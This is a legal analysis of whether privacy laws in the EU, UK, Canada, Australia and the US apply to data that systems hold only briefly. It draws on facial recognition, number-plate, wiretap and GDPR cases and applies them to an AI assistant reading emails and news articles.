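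The court also changed its view of where the harm lies. In 2008 it had focused on what the police might later do with a record, but in 2018 it focused on the check itself, after which drivers may continue unhindered only if the police files hold nothing relevant about them. The judges thought people in a free society should be able to move about without the state arbitrarily registering them or making them prove their integrity. They saw the same harm when the check was automated and drivers did not notice it, and they thought automation considerably expanded what the police could do.

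This reasoning does not count against speed cameras, which measure every car but photograph only those that break the limit, and so collect no personal data about anyone else. A filter that runs before a system collects identifying data can prevent it from collecting any about most people, while a filter that runs afterwards can only delete what the system has already collected.

The ruling concerned state power under the German constitution and did not interpret the GDPR. It treated number plates as less personal than faces, so *Facial recognition technologies in the public sector*, a scholarly study of German law, argues that the ruling's conclusions apply even more strongly to facial recognition.

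### Faces held for milliseconds

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras on vans or poles filmed passers-by, and software turned each face into a set of measurements and compared them with those of 400 to 800 people on a watchlist. The system could scan 50 faces a second and may have scanned about 500,000 over around 50 deployments. If it found no match, it deleted the image and the measurements immediately, and no officer could see them. The police kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days.

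Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition three months later. He sued, and the police replied that the process was almost instantaneous and that no human had access to his measurements. They also argued that they processed personal data only about people on the watchlist, because they could name only those people.

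In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the High Court held that the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies if a system captures, stores and processes biometric data "even momentarily". It also held that the data were personal because they singled Bridges out from everyone else, whether or not the police knew his name. Bridges lost for other reasons and appealed, and the Court of Appeal worked from the same findings.

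Canadian regulators dealt with a commercial version at Cadillac Fairview, a large owner of shopping centres. The company put cameras behind the glass of its touch-screen maps and, in the summer of 2018, ran software on them in 12 centres. To help the company study its visitors, the software estimated the age and sex of people in front of the map. The practice came to light when a visitor to a Calgary centre photographed a screen displaying code with the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". Cadillac Fairview told the regulators that the software worked in real time, captured nothing and identified nobody.

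The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), conducted with the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia, found that facial analysis software collected personal information when it held a photograph of each face for a few milliseconds. The software collected personal information again when it turned the photograph into a numerical representation of the face, even though it then overwrote the photograph.

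The investigators also found that the company's contractor had kept 5,061,324 of these numerical representations on a decommissioned server, and could not say why because the programmer responsible had left. An expert report commissioned by Cadillac Fairview had called the stored results anonymous, but the expert had seen only parts of the code and some correspondence. The retained data would have been enough for a finding against the company, so the commissioners' view on data held for milliseconds, which Cadillac Fairview has never accepted, is less tested than the court rulings.

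The same investigation cleared the company over its tracking of phones through its centres. The company had used scrambled device identifiers and approximate locations, and the commissioners saw no serious possibility of linking these to a person. The Canadian statutes therefore did not cover this data, however long the company held it, though they did cover recognisable faces held for only a few milliseconds.

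The shortest period comes from Australia, where the hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition between November 2018 and November 2021 to look for people it considered a high risk, such as repeat offenders. According to *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, the system operated in 63 stores, compared faces in working memory and took 4.17 milliseconds on average. The Privacy Commissioner found in October 2024 that Bunnings had breached the Privacy Act, and Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to set the finding aside.

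Bunnings argued that holding a face in memory for 4.17 milliseconds was not collection. It had a stronger legal basis for this than the Czech or Welsh authorities, because the Australian Act defines collection narrowly. Pointon Partners' *To scan or not to scan* explains that the tribunal first had to decide whether there was any collection, which the Act recognises only if an organisation collects information for inclusion in a record or a generally available publication. The GDPR has no such condition. *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026) reports that the tribunal still rejected the argument in February 2026.

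### Does a machine that forgets intrude on anyone?

Four of these systems sorted people. The Czech app controlled who could enter, the German and Welsh systems identified people for police to stop, and Bunnings' system identified people for staff to watch. Someone who passes such a check has still been checked, and would have faced consequences if the result had been different. Deleting the data afterwards cannot undo the check. The German court set out this reasoning most fully, and it is the best explanation of why judges in different legal systems gave so little weight to how quickly the data was deleted.

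This explanation does not fit the Canadian case well. Nobody treated shoppers differently because of the ages the map estimated, and the commissioners relied mainly on the breadth of the statutory definitions. They also quoted the High Court's judgment in *Bridges*, so the five decisions are not all independent support for the same conclusion.

The opposing view is easy to sympathise with. UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* observes that nobody could object if the police posted scores of officers with perfect memories to look out for 800 wanted people, and asks why a computer should not do the same job more cheaply. The computer arguably intrudes less, because an officer may recognise a neighbour and mention it at home, while the software deletes the data of everyone who isn't on the list. If privacy depends on what other people know about us, a scan that nobody sees or can recover does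 not reduce it. Germany's highest court accepted something close to this view for ten years, and two of the seven judges did not join the decision to change position.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal refused to treat facial recognition like photography or ordinary CCTV because the technology was novel, most of the many people scanned were of no interest to the police, the data was legally sensitive and the processing was automated. Novelty wears off, and those who disagree with the court count automation as a merit. Scale is a better reason. No force could post enough officers to compare half a million faces with a list, and automated systems remove that limit on surveillance. People who pass a camera also risk being wrongly matched. In the deployment on the Cardiff shopping street, the system reported ten possible matches, and two were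 wrong.

These replies are much weaker when no comparison or decision follows. Suppose the newspaper's page has a sidebar with headlines about other local people, and the assistant's software removes it before the model reads the article. Nobody wanted those names, and the people named are not affected. The German court still exempts incidental capture close to this, but the GDPR's definition contains no such exemption, so even the sidebar is probably processed. The cases of the doctor and the relative differ because the user asked about the complaint and the system searched for the email.

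### Storage on a user's device

Another EU rule applies to brief storage on phones and computers. With some exceptions, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the reason for cookie banners, requires consent before anyone stores or accesses information on a user's device. The rule protects the device, so it applies even if the information is not about an identifiable person.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained what counts as storage under the ePrivacy Directive in its Guidelines 2/2023. According to Clym's summary of the draft, *New guideline on the ePrivacy Directive open for public consultation*, the directive sets no upper or lower limit on how long information must be stored. Under the final version, information counts as stored even if it is in RAM or the device's processor only while the device is using it. The Second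 Circuit, by contrast, thought 1.2 seconds in a buffer was too short to count as a copy under American copyright law.

Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* calls this a surprisingly wide reading, under the heading "The landgrab". The criticism is fair, since almost everything a program does puts something into RAM, so a definition of storage that includes RAM excludes very little. Any limits have to come from the exceptions, which the EDPB says the guidelines do not deal with. The guidelines also do not bind courts. They do not cover an app that only uses information on the device, without sending it anywhere. For AI, the rule therefore matters most when an assistant built into a browser or phone reads something there and sends it to the provider.

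### Whether the law applies and what it then requires

In all five disputes, the court or regulator found that the law applied. They differed on whether the scanning was lawful.

| System | How long it held data it did not need | Was the use lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Czech certificate app | While on the phone's screen | No, according to the Czech court that later decided the case |
| Bavarian number-plate scanning | Seconds | Partly, because the statute went too far in some respects |
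| South Wales facial recognition | Almost no time, apart from CCTV footage | No, because the rules left officers too much discretion |
| Cadillac Fairview's maps | Milliseconds for photographs, much longer for numerical representations | No, because shoppers had not expressly consented |
| Bunnings' facial recognition | 4.17 milliseconds on average | Yes without consent, but Bunnings broke the rules on openness and notice |

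At this second stage, the German judges found that the interference weighed significantly less because the system finished within seconds and deleted the data before anyone learned of them. But the scanning was secret and included people who had given no cause for it, so the interference was still of "considerable weight". The police therefore needed a specific reason for scanning and an important interest to protect.

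In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal called automatic and almost instantaneous deletion "crucial", and wanted the rules to require it rather than describe it. It considered the effect on Bridges negligible. He argued that the court should also consider the effect on everyone else who had walked past, but the judges answered that a slight effect does not become more serious because many people experience it. This is hard to reconcile with the German ruling, in which the number of people scanned without cause made the interference more serious. The British judges were considering two particular deployments, and they accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require a court to consider the effect on more people.

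The police lost anyway, because their policies did not say clearly who could be on a watchlist or where officers could put the cameras, and fast deletion could not fix that. The Czech measure failed for a similar reason. According to *Data Protection in the Context of Healthcare* (2025), a report on the later Czech judgment, the decree did not explicitly define the purpose of the processing.

The two stages are clearest in the Bunnings case. The Commissioner and the tribunal agreed that the company had collected sensitive information, but disagreed about whether it needed consent. The Commissioner had found the scanning of thousands of customers disproportionate. The tribunal applied an exception for dealing with unlawful activity because, as Bright Law's *Case note* explains, it considered facial recognition a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders. It still upheld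 the findings that Bunnings had not been open about the system or given customers proper notice. Bunnings had to inform customers even if it deleted their facial data after four milliseconds. According to the OAIC, the Australian regulator's office, the company should also have made a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the risks.

Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* states its concern in its title. Mallesons thinks the ruling depends too much on its facts to approve facial recognition generally, and OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* says the bar remains high. This disagreement would not have arisen if the tribunal had accepted the argument about milliseconds, because the duties on notice and risk assessment would not have applied to the non-matching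 faces.

Fast deletion makes it harder to bring complaints as well as to request access. South Wales Police could not check whether their system had scanned Bridges. They conceded that it had, but only so that the court could decide the law. Without that concession, the High Court would still have accepted his presence near the cameras as enough proof. The doctor, who had no part in the user's conversation, would have no similar way to show that an assistant had read the article.

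## Where do privacy laws treat brief handling more leniently, and where more strictly?

Immediately deleting faces and number plates did not take the scanning systems outside data protection law. Some narrower privacy laws, most of them American, do depend on how long a company holds information or whether a message is still in transit. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so each sector has its own rules and exceptions. Several of these are more lenient when a company handles information only briefly, but wiretap law protects a message most strongly before it arrives.

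### Couriers of health records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most American healthcare providers, health insurers and the clearinghouses that process their bills. A company that handles patients' information for one of them is usually its "business associate". The two must sign a contract, and the company must secure the information and report breaches. A courier that only carries a hospital's records counts as a conduit and has none of these duties.

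The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) called HIPAA's conduit exception "a narrow one" in *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013). It covers the postal service, parcel companies and their electronic equivalents, such as internet service providers that only transmit data. A conduit may look at the information at random or infrequently, for example to check that data are reaching their destination, and may store it temporarily, but only as part of the transmission. A storage company is a business associate even if nobody there opens a file. HHS acknowledged that both kinds of company have an opportunity to look at the information, but distinguished them by "the transient versus persistent nature of that opportunity".

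Handling must be brief to qualify for the conduit exception, but brevity is not enough. According to HHS, an organisation that locates patients' records and manages their exchange between hospitals is not a conduit, because it needs access to the information to do its job. By the same reasoning, the provider of an AI system that summarises a patient's notes is a business associate even if the notes stay in memory for two seconds, because the system must read them to summarise them.

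Cloud companies later asked for the conduit exception. According to Physicians Practice's *Using a Cloud Service Provider?* (2016), HHS reinforced that the exception does not apply to them. HHS's *Can a CSP be considered to be a “conduit”* answers "Generally, no," even for a company that holds only encrypted data and has no key. A company that both stores and transmits health data is a business associate for the transmission too, so it cannot claim the exception for that part of its service.

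Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) reports that the director of HHS's enforcement office wants organisations to apply the security rules to AI as they would to any other technology. The office listed the exposure of health information without a business associate agreement among the risks. AI companies seem to accept this. OpenAI's *HIPAA-Eligible Endpoints* (2026) requires customers who send health data to sign an agreement and to have either zero data retention or a modified form of abuse monitoring, so quick deletion does not replace the contract. The eligible services include some that keep data, such as vector stores.

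HIPAA does not cover the relative's email in the example, because the relative sent it to a private person. It would apply if the doctor's clinic used the same assistant to summarise the relative's medical record.

### A child's voice

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, began counting recordings of a child's voice as personal information. Companies with voice search then asked whether they needed consent if they turned speech into text and deleted the recording almost instantly.

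In its *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017), the FTC said that a company has collected a recording of a child's voice as soon as it gathers it, however long it keeps it. The COPPA rule does let deletion undo a collection in one situation, where a service strips personal details from children's posts before publishing them. The FTC read that provision as meant for information that arrives by accident, not for speech that a voice service invites from a child.

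The FTC nevertheless promised not to take action over recordings that a company uses only in place of written words and then deletes at once. Some children cannot write yet, and some disabled people need voice commands. The FTC also saw little risk that anyone would use such a short-lived file to contact a child. In FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) the promise became a formal exception. The current text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets these conditions:

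- The company collects a recording of the child's voice and no other personal information.
- It uses the recording to respond to the child's specific request and for nothing else.
- It does not disclose the recording.
- It deletes the recording immediately after responding.

The company must also describe the practice in its online privacy notice. The FTC reasoned in 2017 that parents might otherwise not know that the service made recordings or that it destroyed them.

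A voice assistant that tells a child what otters eat can meet these conditions. They are harder to meet for a chatbot that holds a conversation, because children mention their names, schools and friends. JD Supra's *From the Mouths of Babes*, a commentary on the 2017 policy, warns that deleting the audio does not help if the transcript contains personal information. The exception also does not let a company pass the material on to develop AI. Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* explains that disclosing a child's information for AI training requires separate parental consent.

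The FTC has made exceptions for specific uses rather than for brief handling in general. kidSAFE, a certification programme for children's services, asked it to extend the exception for voice to faces and fingerprints, for example where a service turns a child's photograph into a cartoon and deletes the original. The FTC replied that it lacked the evidence to go further. It made another exception in February 2026. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Issues COPPA Policy Statement on Age Verification*, the FTC will not act against general or mixed-audience services that collect personal information solely to work out a user's age. McDermott's *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement* lists conditions close to those for voice, including no other use, prompt deletion and limited disclosure.

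### California's "short-term, transient use"

California's general privacy act comes closest to naming transient processing as its own category. It lists "short-term, transient use" among the "business purposes" for which a company may use personal information. In the wording reproduced by Vote Smart, a site that publishes bills, the company may not disclose the information to another third party, build a profile of the consumer, or alter the consumer's experience outside the current interaction. The company's use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate, according to the text on the legislation database LegiPlex.

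The clause gives advertising as its example. A website may show an ad for running shoes beside an article about running, as long as the ad does not follow the reader elsewhere. The act still applies, and the company must still tell consumers what it collects. The main benefit to the company is that consumers' right to limit its use of sensitive information, such as health data, does not cover short-term, transient uses.

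A single answer from an AI assistant fits this clause well if the information it uses is about the person asking. Agent memory doesn't fit, because its purpose is to change later conversations. The clause also doesn't suit the doctor or the relative, because neither has a "current interaction" with the company. The drafters seem to have been thinking of a single consumer using a single website.

### A face signature that identified nobody

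Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to get written permission before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature found each face in a photograph, standardised the image and computed a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had switched on face recognition. Each signature existed for a tiny fraction of a second before the feature deleted it, whether or not it matched.

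In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected the trial judge's reason for ruling for Facebook, which was that the company could not possibly get permission from every stranger in a photograph. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act protects any "person", not only customers. Facebook still won because its face signatures could not identify Zellmer. It made templates only for its users, and nobody could turn the numbers in a signature back into a face. Zellmer pointed out that the software could predict age and gender from a signature, but the judges answered that gender rules out only about half the population and that the software had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman.

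In a footnote in *Zellmer*, the court left open whether creating a signature and deleting it almost immediately would count as collecting it, so the case is weaker support for quick deletion than it looks. Williams, in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Could Lower BIPA Risk but Threat Remains*, suggests that the case may help businesses that discard non-matching scans, but notes that it does not bind Illinois courts. Identification is also at issue in a later suit over voiceprints. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, a California federal judge let the suit continue because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained the recordings in a form that could identify the speaker.

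The English High Court took a broader view in *Bridges*, holding it enough that the software distinguished one man from everyone else. It would be hard to keep an AI system that reads text outside privacy law under either approach, because the relative's email still contains a name and an address after it is turned into tokens.

### Messages on their way

Article 5(1) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive prohibits anyone other than the users of a communications service from listening to, tapping or storing their communications without the consent of the users concerned, unless a law authorises it. However, it allows the technical storage needed to convey a message, as long as the message stays confidential. The directive's preamble describes this storage as automatic, intermediate and transient, and limits it to the time needed for transmission and traffic management. The exception covers a mail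 server that holds a message until the next server is ready, but not an AI feature that summarises the message on the way, because delivery doesn't require a summary.

The preamble also treats an email's transmission as complete once the addressee collects it. An assistant that searches last month's mail therefore probably falls outside this prohibition, though the GDPR still applies.

American law similarly distinguishes messages in transit from stored ones, and people have argued over the distinction for decades. The Wiretap Act of 1968, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986, makes it a crime to intercept messages intentionally. A companion statute gives stored messages weaker protection, and a service provider does not violate it by opening messages on its own servers. Whether an email counts as in transit or stored can therefore determine whether its provider commits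 a crime by reading it.

The 1986 amendments define electronic storage to include "any temporary, intermediate storage" of a message that is incidental to its transmission. If a message in storage could not also be in transit, an email would lose the stronger protection for messages in transit each time it reached a computer on its route.

Bradford Councilman was vice president of Interloc, which listed rare and out-of-print books online and gave dealers email addresses. Prosecutors alleged that in January 1998 he had an employee change the program that sorted incoming mail. Before delivering any message from Amazon to a dealer, the program put a copy in a mailbox that Councilman could open. Interloc copied thousands of messages this way, and its staff read them hoping to learn what a competitor was doing.

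Both sides agreed that each message was in the server's working memory or on its hard disks when the program copied it. Councilman argued that the Wiretap Act therefore did not apply. Congress had written "electronic storage" into the definition of wire communications, which covers telephone calls, but not into the definition of electronic communications. He inferred that Congress had deliberately excluded stored emails because people expect less privacy for messages inside computers. The trial judge and a divided panel of three appeal judges accepted the argument.

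In *United States v. Councilman* (2005), the full First Circuit reversed the earlier rulings. It found the inference weak because the two definitions are not parallel. Congress added the storage clause to an existing 1968 definition but wrote the other definition from scratch in 1986. The newer definition lists four exceptions, and messages in brief storage are not among them. The court concluded that Councilman's reading was inconsistent with Congress's intent. It had to assume that the allegations were true, and it decided only that the prosecution could go ahead.

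There is a strong practical argument for this result. If protection lapsed whenever a message paused, an eavesdropper could tap the computers instead of the wires. But several other appeals courts have held that taking a message from electronic storage is not interception, so *Councilman* does not settle the law nationally. Brief storage helped the company in the Cablevision case over television buffers, but it did not help Councilman because the pause was part of the transmission that the statute protects.

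### AI systems on the line

Federal wiretap law usually allows interception if one party to the communication consents. California requires the consent of every party, and its Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 lets individuals sue for $5,000 per violation. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that plaintiffs use three of the Act's provisions against AI products. Section 631 prohibits unauthorised interception of communications in transit, section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on confidential communications, and section 632.7 covers certain mobile and cordless calls.

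A business cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation, so companies that supply AI to call centres argue that they are only an extension of the business, like a tape recorder. In deciding whether this defence works, some judges ask whether the supplier actually used the calls for its own purposes, while others ask only whether it was capable of doing so.

*Ambriz v. Google* is an example of the second approach. Google sells a call-centre product whose virtual agent talks to callers, then transcribes and analyses the conversation to support the human who takes over. Misael Ambriz, who had called Verizon several times, accused Google of wiretapping his conversations with both the virtual agent and Verizon's staff, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024). The court dismissed the complaint in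 June 2024 but let him amend it. The amended complaint also covered calls to other companies, including Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot.

On 10 February 2025 the court refused to dismiss the amended suit against Google because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the company could use the calls to improve its AI models. Under the capability test, they did not need to show that it had done so. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) traces the court's reasoning to an earlier California case, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*. The judge had to accept the allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling does not establish that Google broke the law (Top Class Actions, 2025).

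If the test is actual use, a supplier that uses the call only to answer the caller and then deletes it has a good defence. Under the capability test, deletion helps only if it removes the supplier's ability to exploit the call. The capability test has some merit, because callers cannot find out what the supplier does afterwards. But nearly every cloud AI service handles its customers' words in readable form for at least a moment, and if that counts as capability, hardly any supplier could be a mere tool. The test is more workable if courts give weight to contracts and technical controls that prevent reuse.

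Other judges have since let similar claims proceed:

- A woman ordering a pizza by phone from Domino's said she thought she was talking to an employee, when an AI company called ConverseNow was recording her name, address and card details. The court applied the capability test, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025).
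- In November 2025 a court in southern California rejected the argument that Invoca, which turns recorded calls into dashboards and searchable transcripts, was merely an extension of its client. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the court acknowledged the split between the two tests.

Newer complaints target weaknesses in the suppliers' defence. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call "will be recorded". She argues that this did not tell her an outside AI company was listening, and she quotes SoundHound's privacy policy to show that the company uses conversations to improve its services. *Chamberlain v. Granola* concerns a meeting assistant that takes sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so other participants see no bot in the call. The user's consent would normally satisfy federal law, but not when someone intercepts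 a message in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The plaintiff argues that Granola's breaches of California law are such wrongs.

*Thele v. Google*, about Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet, is the case closest to an assistant reading an inbox. The plaintiffs alleged that Google switched the features on by default without users' knowledge. In July 2026 the court dismissed the complaint because, as Bleicher and Landis explain, the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed or said how this access had harmed them. They could not seek an injunction either, since they could turn the features off. They have since amended their complaint.

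That last reason would not apply to the relative, who has no control over the settings in someone else's mailbox. The first reason would be a serious obstacle, because a person outside the account is even less likely to learn what the system read.

When a message is read still matters in these suits. Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit* reports that in November 2026 a judge let a California wiretap claim continue against a laser hair removal chain accused of sharing health information with Google. The judge allowed the claim because a customer had plausibly alleged that her messages were read in transit.

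### The relative's email

The lenient rules, apart from *Zellmer*, have similar conditions.

| Rule | Permitted purpose | How long | Other uses and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA conduit | Carrying the information | As long as transmission requires | Only random or infrequent access |
| COPPA voice exception | Answering the child's request | Until the response, then immediate deletion | None |
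| FTC age-check policy | Determining the user's age | No longer than the check needs | No other use, limited disclosure |
| California's transient use | The current interaction | "Short-term", with no fixed limit | No profile, no disclosure to another third party |
| ePrivacy Article 5(1) | Conveying the message | As long as transmission requires | The message must stay confidential |

Suppose the assistant searches the user's mailbox, opens the relative's email and compares it with the article about the doctor. Answering that request is a single purpose, but using the answer later for training adds another. A saved chat that keeps the email data fails the deletion condition. Zero data retention on a business account would come much closer to meeting it. Saving a memory note that the relative was once the doctor's patient would start a profile.

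Disclosure is easier to overlook. Showing the user an extract from an email they already have reveals nothing new, but the assistant also has to find news about the doctor, and it may write its own search terms. If it sends the doctor's name and the relative's diagnosis together to an outside search engine, it has passed health information to a third party, even though the request looked entirely private.

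A careful provider could meet all four conditions by deleting the material after answering, keeping it out of training and memory, and taking search terms only from the user's question. The conditions would be a sensible starting point for an AI rule, but the existing exceptions would still not fit the email, because the assistant reads a message about someone who made no request and received no notice. A company that records a child's voice is recording the person who asked the question, and California's clause concerns a consumer's own interaction. Conduits do handle information about people who asked for nothing, but they are not supposed to read it.

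Wiretap law adds little if the email arrived weeks ago, because the assistant is reading a delivered message with the recipient's permission. The legal risk is greater for an agent that runs whenever new mail arrives. It probably reads each message just after delivery, but a plaintiff could argue that it reads the message during transmission, as in *Councilman*. The user's consent would normally be enough under federal law, but section 631 would also require the relative's consent.

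## Which data protection duties fall on a system that reads personal data only to answer?

In the EU, a provider that deletes an article or email as soon as it has answered must still comply with the GDPR, because even momentary automated handling of personal data is processing. Deletion fulfils some of the GDPR's duties, makes others easier or harder to perform, and has no effect on the rest.

### Who has to comply

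Most of the duties fall on the controller. In the example, that could be the user, a business that supplies the assistant to its staff, or the company that runs it.

The user normally has no GDPR duties to the doctor, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts a "purely personal or household activity", and looking into a relative's former doctor is a good example. The Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer wrote web pages about her colleagues, mentioning that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that this was health data and that the exemption does not cover publication to an indefinite number of people. A user who posts the assistant's findings on a public forum would therefore lose the exemption. It also does not cover a hospital manager who asks the same question at work.

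The GDPR's exemption for people's private activities does not cover the company behind the assistant. According to the preamble, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means of processing personal data for those activities.

A business that deploys an assistant is usually the controller. The EDPS gives the example of an EU institution that buys a recruitment tool, enters its own applicants' data and writes the prompts. The institution is the controller for that use, and the seller, which has no access to the data, is not involved in it. The company that runs a consumer assistant decides which sources the software may search and what it keeps, so it is normally a controller for at least those decisions. Promising to delete everything immediately does not change this and may support treating the company as a controller, since choosing a retention period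 can be evidence of control.

The EDPS also allocates responsibility for an answer by its origin. The user may be responsible if the answer contains inferences from personal data in the prompt, and the provider is responsible if the answer comes from the training data. A page that the software fetched is part of neither the prompt nor the training data. It would be sensible to extend the rule by making whoever chose the source responsible, which for an open web search is mostly the provider.

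Agents complicate this because one request can pass through several companies' tools. The Council of Europe warns that it may be hard to tell which company in such a chain is a controller, joint controller or processor. In a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy, and warned against defining an agent's purposes very broadly just to leave room for open-ended tasks. Spain's data protection authority, in guidance on agents published a month later, also leaves responsibility with the controller and advises organisations to separate the memories an agent builds up in different activities.

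### The search engine as controller

The closest precedent for a provider that reads other people's web pages concerns Google's search engine. In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to the Spanish data protection authority that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper pages from 1998 announcing an auction of property to recover social security debts he had long since settled. The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully on a ministry's order, but upheld his complaint against Google.

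In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that Google was a controller of the personal data on the web pages its search engine processed, because it collected, stored, organised and disclosed the data and decided why and how to do so. The Court also stressed that anyone who searches for a name gets a structured overview of that person's life, which would otherwise be very hard to assemble. Google had argued that its search engine handled all web pages alike, without picking out personal data, and that it had no control over their content. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen had largely agreed, advising that a search operator is not generally a controller of the data on those pages.

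The Court limited the operator's obligations to what it can do "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google must consider requests to remove links from the results of a search for a person's name, even if the linked page is lawful and stays online. The person's rights generally outweigh Google's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page, but may not if the person has a role in public life.

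The ruling created a problem with sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing data on health, religion, political opinions and similar matters unless an exception applies. A search engine indexes millions of pages containing such data and cannot ask everyone concerned for consent, so applying the ban literally would have made web search unlawful.

In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the EU Court of Justice considered whether the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines. Google had refused to remove links for four people in France, and the French data protection authority, the CNIL, had sided with Google. The linked pages included a satirical montage about a politician's alleged affair, an article naming a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology, and reports of a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children. The Court held that the ban applies to search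 operators, but only because they list the pages, and only through a check that follows a request from the person concerned. The operator must then ask whether an exception applies, for example because the person has manifestly made the information public. If none does, it may keep the link only if this is strictly necessary for internet users' freedom of information.

The Court added that when search results concern old criminal proceedings, the operator must rearrange them so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, even if a link may stay. It must do this at the latest when it receives the request.

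### How well the precedent fits retrieval

There is a reasonable case for treating an assistant that reads open web pages the same way, because other people wrote the pages and the provider cannot review them all before a user asks. The reason for making Google a controller applies even more strongly to an assistant, because it writes the overview itself and saves the user from opening the links.

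The remedy also transfers well. If the doctor objects to an outdated article, the provider can stop its software from using that page to answer questions about the doctor, without retraining the model. Similarly, the German data protection authorities' joint conference (DSK) says in its guidance on retrieval, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), that operators can easily update, delete and disclose the material in a vector database, unlike what a model has learned in training.

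However, the precedent depends on a search engine's limited capabilities. A search operator in 2019 could not be expected to understand every page it indexed, but a language model processes the text of each page it uses and could often recognise that a passage concerns someone's health before it answers. As capabilities grow, the "powers and capabilities" formula could therefore require providers to do more without waiting for a request. Courts should be slow to infer such a duty, because a cautious filter could also suppress legitimate reporting, such as the complaint about the doctor.

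*GC* fits an assistant's retrieval of pages better than it fits the answer. Under *GC*, a search engine is responsible because it lists somebody else's page, but an assistant writes its own statement. If the assistant wrongly writes that the doctor has a drinking problem, no publisher is responsible for that sentence, and there is little reason to let the provider wait for a complaint before the ban applies. In *Russmedia*, the marketplace case, the Court required checks before publication, but that service published to everyone, while an assistant answers one person. Retrieval from open pages is probably closer to *GC* than to *Russmedia*.

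The relative's email falls outside the precedent altogether. It was never public, so internet users have no freedom of information interest in it.

### A legal basis for reading about the doctor

Every controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The doctor has not consented and has no contract with the provider, so the provider will normally rely on legitimate interests. The provider must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the doctor's interests do not outweigh it. The user wants to know about a complaint, and no less intrusive method would answer the question. The balance probably favours the provider because the article concerns professional conduct that a newspaper has already reported.

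Deletion gives providers only limited help in this balance. The DSK, citing the EDPB, looks for safeguards beyond those the law requires. The GDPR already requires controllers to delete personal data they no longer need, so deleting the article after use is largely the legal minimum. A short reading still intrudes less than a lasting file, as Germany's constitutional court accepted for number plates, and a provider can fairly rely on that, but it cannot also count deletion as an extra safeguard.

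The EDPS points out that EU institutions cannot rely on legitimate interests and usually need a task laid down in EU law. Without such a task, an institution generally cannot lawfully read the article, even briefly.

A model may be unlawful even if the article was never used to train it. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 considers how unlawful training may affect a model's later use, and the DSK concludes that adding retrieval does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful. The DSK also warns that the model may link personal data in the retrieved documents to personal data it learned in training, which could breach the rule that data be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. This may go unnoticed because the link need not be visible in the answer. In the doctor's case, an old rumour from the training data could affect the summary of a new article.

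### The relative's health data

The article about the doctor may mention patients' illnesses, but the relative's email is the harder case. Article 9 of the GDPR lists ten exceptions to its ban on processing health data. A company's legitimate interests are not among them, and the relative has neither explicitly consented nor made the illness public. Google says it relies on legitimate interests for Gemini's email summaries, but that basis alone cannot justify processing the health information in them.

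The provider also cannot avoid the ban on processing sensitive data by showing that most of the email is harmless. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

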